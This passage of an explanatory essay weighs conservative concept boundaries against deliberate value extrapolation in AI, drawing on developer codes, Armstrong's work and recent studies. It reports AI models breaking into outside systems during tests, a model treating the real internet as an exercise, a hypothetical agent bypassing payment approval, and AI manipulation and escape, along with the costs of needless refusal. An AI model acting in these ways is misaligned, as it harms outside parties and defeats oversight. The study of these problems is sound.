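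None of these figures measures how much a conservative concept would reduce an AI's usefulness. The filters block kinds of harm that their makers have named and let everything else through. A conservative boundary admits only what resembles clear positive examples, so it would probably refuse far more. The unanimous system for translating questions about geography gives a better idea of the loss, since it made no errors but recovered far fewer queries than the best conventional system.

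### Where the cost falls

How much a conservative concept reduces an AI's usefulness depends on whether the method or the result is new. In 2026, AI systems proved major mathematical theorems, and a computer program then checked every step of the proofs, so it didn't matter how strange the arguments were. "Correct proof" has an exact test, so nobody had to extend a value to a new kind of case. A conservative concept of a good outcome would therefore have reduced usefulness very little here, though conservative planning might have ruled out the proofs altogether.

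A lot of valuable work can be checked by a test, including rewriting software so that it behaves exactly as before, or finding a cheaper route for a delivery van. But a test can miss things people care about. Someone still has to confirm that a formal statement is the theorem people wanted, and a program can pass every test of its functions while leaking its users' data.

New outcomes are harder to judge. Suppose a drug removed the need for sleep. Trials could measure its effects on the heart and memory precisely, but none of the healthy people in an AI's examples lived without sleeping. Whether such a life counts as "healthy" depends on what people think of it, and perhaps on what happens to families and working hours once many people take the drug. A new form of shared parenthood, or a new way for a town to make decisions, raises the same difficulty. A conservative AI would decline to call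 any of these good. Asking people wouldn't help it the way asking a mentor helps a trainee surgeon, because nobody has a record of being right about such outcomes.

The AI could still predict the drug's effects and leave the decision to people. Its refusal would then mostly cause delay. That is serious for a treatment that would save thousands of lives a year, but people already accept some delay when they require clinical trials. Refusal is a bigger problem if the AI is supposed to act on its own in a changing world, since more and more of its decisions would fall outside the old examples.

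### Whether competition loosens the boundary

Developers might agree that caution is worth the lost usefulness and still abandon it under competition. The argument is that refusals reduce a developer's sales or speed, rivals who refuse less will gain what the cautious developer loses, and developers will therefore loosen the boundary to keep up.

The first premise is much more true in some cases than in others. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent is unlikely to drive many customers away, though the laboratory may leave. Questions can reduce an agent's usefulness more than refusals do. If an agent could finish a job in an hour but has to wait 15 hours overnight for one answer, the job takes 16 hours. The agent can save some of that time by working on other parts of the job while it waits.

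Contrary to the second premise, many customers care at least as much about avoiding accidents as about avoiding refusals. A company that gives an agent access to its payment system will pay extra for one that stops when it is unsure, because the company bears the loss if the agent guesses wrong. This reply holds only for harm to the customer. When Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the owners of those systems hadn't commissioned the tests, so they had no way to reward a more careful supplier.

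Suppose a looser boundary brings a developer an extra $10 million a year and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the change is bad overall. But if the developer and its customers would bear only a tenth of the damage, their expected loss is $2 million, and the market rewards the change. Making developers liable for harm to outsiders would remove much of this incentive, if courts could trace the harm and the developer could pay.

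Lost sales don't automatically lead to a looser boundary either. A developer can also make the boundary more accurate, as Anthropic did when it cut needless refusals between 2025 and 2026. This works best where engineers can collect more examples of the disputed cases. It helps less with the sleepless patient, because the doubt there is about what people value, and more examples of ordinary health wouldn't settle it.

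Shared rules could remove the disadvantage by binding every rival, but they would have to cover the models that customers might switch to, and somebody would have to check compliance. Even one company's rules can leave gaps in coverage. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for MAI, its own family of models. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the code doesn't extend to other models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. A customer who finds an MAI model too ready to stop could therefore switch to another model that Microsoft hosts.

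The argument holds when caution mainly protects people other than the buyer, rivals are about equally capable, and no common rule applies to them. When a tool's mistakes harm its buyer, competition may even favour the narrower boundary.

### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers now write down how their models should behave in situations their instructions don't cover. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier by tonight, but the manager who must approve the payment is away, and the agent has found a way to pay without approval.

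Microsoft's draft has the firmest rule for this. As Hennis describes it, an MAI model will fail at its task rather than meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, after which the model may not continue or restart without new authorisation. Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, so the agent couldn't treat a note in the supplier's email as approval. It should leave the bill unpaid. Someone still has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" violation, and if the model decides, it is again applying a learned concept to a new case.

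The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on prior agreement. An agent should work within a scope agreed with its user, including which side effects are acceptable and when the work must end. When it is unsure, it should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the disruption of stopping to ask. Because a payment is hard to reverse, an agent that is unsure about one should ask.

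Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leaves more to judgement. Claude should have a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour, and should raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution also treats needless caution as a real drawback and encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer. But if Claude can't finish the task legitimately, it should report that rather than bypass a safeguard. The agent might prepare the payment, leave it unsent and try to reach another manager.

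All three texts would leave the money where it is and treat failure as an acceptable result. Accepting failure matters because a model trained only to finish tasks has a reason to reinterpret whatever would stop it. The texts differ in how much they have shaped models so far. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, objects strongly to what Anthropic's constitution tells Claude about its possible moral status. His *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the document "plays a crucial role" in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Microsoft's own draft is not yet used in training but should guide the development of models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

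Training a model on such a text doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The constitution tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply, but Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of an exercise. Hennis advises companies to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the supplier intends, and to test the behaviours it describes precisely enough to check. For example, a company can set an agreed stopping condition and see whether the model stops.

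## The rival plan: extending values on purpose

An AI that stops or asks whenever a case is unclear is useful only while most cases are clear. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the radioactive burrito example, doesn't expect most cases to stay clear. Training data never cover everything a capable AI will meet, and they can't cover future inventions, including the AI's own. Refusing to act doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction also has consequences that the AI may not be able to judge by its old values. Armstrong therefore wants AI systems to extend their values on purpose, and he sees learning to do this well as the main task.

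### How concepts come apart

Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI trained on that definition, which would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The definition had worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always came together. Then medicine advanced, and someone whose heart had stopped could be out of bed the next day. Doctors redefined death as brain death, and they would have to change the definition again if anyone learned to repair brains.

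Armstrong, writing with Rebecca Gorman, distinguishes two kinds of breakdown and a remedy for each:

- Model splintering happens when features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in another.
- Value splintering happens when model splintering makes a value, goal or reward function invalid.
- Concept extrapolation means extending a feature or concept from one model of the world to another.
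- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, goal or reward function.

The concept of death splintered when its features stopped occurring together. For an AI whose goal is to prevent deaths, this is also value splintering, and redefining death as brain death would be value extrapolation. Franklin and colleagues hold that every concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, so any of these concepts can splinter.

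A conservative concept of death handles the first transplant fairly well. The patient's heart has stopped but the other signs of death are absent, so the patient is dead on some plausible readings and alive on others, and the AI arrests nobody. But the AI would be just as unsure at the thousandth transplant, unless somebody had told it the answer by then.

Armstrong accepts that a splintered concept can have more than one right successor. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of temperature, which has at least two: the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of warmth.

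### Several readings of one goal

Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people, which earned high reward, and videos of sad people, which earned less. "Make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit these data. Armstrong wants the AI to generate both readings, then either ask which one people meant or find a cautious compromise. He believes, but has not proved, that an AI with a good model of the world would find the first reading fairly easily, since human happiness explains the data far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do.

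His company, Aligned AI, used a simple test to study how to generate readings. Each training image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". People see two possible rules, one about the top digit and one about the bottom. A program could find hundreds, because every curve in every digit separates the two groups. Unlabelled images narrow the choice. If they include zeros above ones and ones above zeros, the program can tell that the top and bottom digits sometimes differ, so it should separate the readings based on each. If they instead include digits with mismatched left and right halves, it should separate the readings based on each half. This method only works once mismatched cases exist, but an AI that invents things may be the first to create them.

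Armstrong treats asking people as a stopgap for current systems. It suits a case Franklin and colleagues describe, where a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays was detecting chest drains, which are used to treat them. A doctor could look at a few images and tell the system which of the two to find. But a more advanced AI might have interpretations that differ over an abstract idea, which it can't show anyone in a picture. The AI could work out how to put the question, but whether it asked fairly would then depend on its motives.

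The cautious compromise is to maximise a mixture such as

log R₁ + log R₂,

where R₁ is the score under one reading and R₂ the score under the other. Suppose the AI has 100 units of effort, and each unit spent on people or on videos adds 1 to the matching score. Spending 90 on people and 10 on videos gives ln 900, or about 6.8. An even split gives ln 2,500, or about 7.8, which is the maximum. Spending everything on one reading gives minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero.

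The AI therefore puts 50 units into making people happy and wastes the other 50 on videos. If it had bet everything on one reading, people would have got either 100 or nothing. That bet also averages 50 when the two readings are equally likely, so the mixture removes the risk of total failure without lowering the average. If the AI is 90 per cent confident in the first reading, it can weight the logarithms by 0.9 and 0.1 and will then put 90 units into making people happy.

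The logarithms also protect against wrong readings that are easy to satisfy. Suppose one unit of effort produces a thousand videos. An AI that maximised R₁ + R₂ would make only videos. In the mixture, the factor of a thousand only adds a constant, ln 1,000, so the AI still splits its effort evenly. When one action satisfies both readings, little effort is wasted. In CoinRun, for example, an agent could pick up the coin on its way to the right-hand wall.

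The result depends heavily on which readings are on the list. If ten equally weighted readings compete for the same effort, each gets 10 units, and a reading that isn't on the list may get none. Armstrong calls getting the right reading onto the list one of the bigger challenges, and thinks most of the problem is solved once it is there.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a harder case. Someone has always wanted a high bank balance. This could mean that they always will, or that they will want a low balance once some unrelated number, such as the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, passes a certain point. If one reading scores an outcome x out of 100 and the other scores it 100 − x, the mixture chooses 50, which isn't the best outcome under either reading. Armstrong agreed that the mixture is "more a placeholder than a full method" and that it fails for directly opposed values. It can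 combine a wish for human flourishing with a wish for paperclips, but not with a wish for suffering.

He answers that the AI should ignore such reversals unless people's behaviour suggests them. If asked, people would say they don't want their values to flip for no reason, and programmers could also add this as a rule. He acknowledges that such rules contain value judgements. A programmer who treats articles in list form as probable clickbait has already judged what is bad for readers. Like unanimity, his plan relies on somebody choosing which readings are plausible, but the two approaches differ in what the AI does when those readings conflict.

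### An AI that runs a company

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained to raise a company's share price. It has learned from examples of good and bad decisions by chief executives and the price changes that followed. He assumes its developers have already prevented crude failures, such as hacking the stock ticker.

The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that serve as companions and personal assistants. The bears are good listeners and very good at running their owners' social media accounts. The AI hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. As it had planned, the public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which brings them great prestige.

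The goal has splintered, because the share price fell to zero while the shareholders arguably gained. People could assess whether they gained by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners. It is harder to decide whether anyone should make such bears. Armstrong designed the story so that most people would want to think longer and learn more, for instance about whether the bears can suffer. The AI did nothing illegal, and launching a product or giving samples to shareholders is normal business.

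A conservative boundary would easily rule out the bears, since no acceptable product in the examples contained human brain tissue. Armstrong's broader argument is about side effects. Suppose the cheapest company that a superintelligent AI could set up would hire someone who then used the salary to make the bears at home. Hiring is ordinary, and a human executive wouldn't foresee the result. An AI that did foresee it would have to decide whether avoiding that person was worth the extra cost. It would face similar choices about everyone whose behaviour the company changes, so Armstrong concludes that it can't decide anything without going beyond human moral experience.

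### How long a limited task stays limited

Defenders of a conservative boundary can reply that nobody has to give an AI this job. An AI that checks invoices doesn't need a view on semi-sentient bears. It can also ignore what employees do with their salaries, as human managers do, but managers can ignore this largely because they don't know. If a manager knew that a candidate planned to do something terrible with the money, most people would expect the manager to act on it. Developers could keep the AI from predicting such things, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

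This reply becomes weaker as the world changes. Suppose 5 per cent of the remaining clear cases become unclear each year, because new kinds of supplier, contract or signature appear. If nobody adds examples, 60 per cent of the original cases are still clear after ten years. If the rate is 20 per cent a year, perhaps because AI speeds up change elsewhere, only 11 per cent are. A limited task therefore stays limited only while people settle new cases about as fast as they appear.

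Conversation may cause trouble sooner than exotic inventions, because even an AI with a limited task has to talk to people. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who speaks only for himself, discusses manipulation. He regards brainwashing as an obvious case and emotional rhetoric as an unclear one. Very capable AIs could also predict and steer people's reactions far better than parents, teachers or advertisers can.

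Asking people where the limit lies may not help. The AI may know that a person will approve if the question is worded one way and object if it is worded another, so the AI's choice of wording decides the answer. A conservative AI could keep to plain statements of fact, but it would still have to choose which facts to mention first. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that systematic manipulation of people by AIs would be an existential catastrophe. He considers the problem urgent because people will be talking to such systems while they work on alignment.

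Deferring to people also requires extending a concept. Armstrong describes this as extending the concept of a well-intentioned assistant, which people know from human examples, to a machine far more capable than the person it assists.

### Frozen values

Limiting an AI's values to today's clear cases also preserves today's values. When the American Declaration of Independence said in 1776 that all men are created equal, nearly everyone who could vote was a man. An AI that had learned "person entitled to vote" from the clear cases of that time would have turned women away, or referred them to officials who would have done the same. Armstrong regards the later extension of the vote to women as a successful extrapolation of the values in that sentence, even though it contradicted what the Declaration's authors intended.

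Reading protective concepts widely would have helped somewhat, because "men" can mean all human beings, so women had the right under at least one plausible reading. But a wide reading can include only the groups that some plausible reading covers.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that trying to lock in today's best guesses forever risks making permanent errors that nobody can see yet. His argument counts against both a fixed boundary and an AI that works out its own extension of human values and then imposes it.

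The path to votes for women is also easier to see in hindsight. An AI in 1800 could have extended the same sentence in many ways, and plenty of people at the time saw no conflict between it and slavery. Armstrong himself doubts that people who started again from human feelings about fairness would necessarily arrive at anything close to today's legal equality. Deliberate extension may therefore produce a reasonable result that differs from the one people would have reached themselves.

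People can also move a conservative boundary by adding new clear examples. Once women vote in every election, they are clear cases of voters, and the AI doesn't need a theory of equality to include them. The AI then follows moral change instead of leading it. The main drawback is that the people who label the examples may benefit from the old boundary, as the men who would have labeled them in 1800 did.

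A cautious AI might also block the experiments that produce new examples. Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, half a century before the US constitution protected that right nationally. Such an AI, in charge of the voters' register, might have stopped this, so people would have needed a quick way to overrule it. Without acting on its own, the AI could still have pointed out that the country's stated principle and its voting rules were hard to reconcile, and left the decision to people.

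Armstrong mentions that people could also avoid some of these choices by not creating beings that blur a concept's boundary, instead of drawing the boundary widely enough to include them. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line isn't clear, and the concept would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive. An AI that refuses to make unfamiliar kinds of beings would avoid creating such cases by default.

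### Whether trained values spread predictably

Anyone who wants to extend an AI's values on purpose needs some idea of what training will do. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training a language model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four openly available models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 49 of those values, one value at a time. For each value, they trained one version of each model on 4,000 pairs of better and worse answers and another on artificial examples of good behaviour, which gave them 392 trained models to compare.

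Each model then faced 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Another language model scored how well its choices fitted each value, from 0 to 1. If a is the average score for a value before training and a′ the score afterwards, the effect of training is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. Doing this for every combination produced a 49-by-66 grid of effects for each model and training method.

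The team tried to predict these grids before training, from how similar the values were to each other. They judged each prediction by its rank correlation with the actual effects, which is 1 when the two put the pairs of values in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity between written descriptions of the values scored only 0.05. The best methods scored 0.45 and used the models' internal activity, for example the average difference in activity between answers that support a value and answers that oppose it. No measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second value more than training on the second affects the first.

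A correlation of 0.45 explains about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so most of the effect of training remained unpredicted. The result for descriptions comes from one standard text-comparison program, and an expert or a more capable model might predict more from the same words. Still, the result should worry developers who list values and assume that similarly worded ones will spread together.

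Some of the structure seems stable. When the team compared which values looked similar inside different trained models, the average correlation was 0.84. They also trained one model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into its conversations and measured how often it returned to them. Models trained on values that looked alike internally returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43, while similarity between the values' descriptions did not reliably predict this. A drawback of choosing values for internal similarity is that two values can both matter even when they conflict.

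Liu and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which models trained to be warmer and more empathetic flattered users more and made substantially more errors. Other researchers found that training on specific good traits improved behaviour broadly. These experiments show how values affect one another, but not whether a model will apply a concept correctly in unclear cases, which is closer to what Armstrong needs to know. For example, training a model to be honest could also make it fair, and it could still misjudge whether a transplant patient is dead.

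### Testing requirements the system has not seen

When developers can't predict how a value will extend, they can test whether it has extended correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define exactly what such a test should measure. They replace a single goal with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has a loss ℓ, which scores mistakes, a distribution D of situations in which it matters, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. If T is the distribution from which the requirements come, a system h should minimise

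P over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ],

the probability that it violates a randomly chosen requirement.

A self-driving car might be required to drive much as people do on ordinary roads and to avoid rare hazards. If developers looked only at the average loss, slightly smoother driving on wide roads could outweigh a serious weakness in emergencies. With a separate threshold for each requirement, a car that already meets the first gains nothing by exceeding it, and it still fails the second if it handles emergencies badly.

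The system trains on some of these requirements and may or may not meet the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a "mis-alignment gap" as the system's average violation across the whole collection minus its average violation on the training requirements. Both averages give disproportionate weight to larger violations. A large gap means that success in training was misleading, while a small one is reassuring only if the system also did well in training.

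They also calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and developers want to rule out a system that misses more than 5 per cent of all requirements by more than 0.1. The developers draw 120 new requirements at random and test the system on 35 fresh situations for each, which makes 4,200 tests. A system that bad has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 120.

This guarantee covers only the collection the requirements came from. If nobody thought to include a requirement about semi-sentient bears, passing doesn't show how a system would treat them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. They also leave open when success on a limited number of training requirements leads to success on new ones, which is the question most relevant to Armstrong's plan.

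### Values that are close enough

How well an AI's values must extend to new cases depends on what the AI does with them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI can extend its concepts safely even if they differ somewhat from human ones. He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree wherever a lie would help it seize power. Similarly, two people can disagree about odd hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy in practice.

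Small differences in a concept matter more when an AI maximises it. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph probably requires a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith therefore prefers AIs that use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and then choosing among the rest by other standards. This supports setting a boundary over trying to perfect the AI's values. But he accepts that an AI pursuing a goal hard will look for ways around its filters. For example, an AI that may not lie might arrange true statements to mislead.

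Carlsmith points out that an AI needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually face, not in every imaginable one. But developers can't safely test it directly in the dangerous situations, because a failure could be irreversible.

Carlsmith is answering the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this. They could make an AI more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work, so that the dangerous cases would look like the ones in training. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

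Carlsmith's later essay makes an exception for cases where people would need careful philosophy to recognise the right answer. Killing people or escaping human control is obviously wrong, but manipulation is often harder to judge. In these harder cases, an AI's concepts, and its way of extending them, may have to be much closer to human ones. Carlsmith suggests first building AIs that reliably avoid the obvious wrongs, then using their help with the subtler questions. The problem of manipulation has to be solved earlier, because people would be relying on those same AIs for advice.

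One critic of this plan replied that people judge philosophy slowly and unreliably, so AIs might surpass them at most tasks while remaining bad at philosophy. People also disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. An AI that extended values as people do would have to favor one tradition over the others or find a compromise between them.
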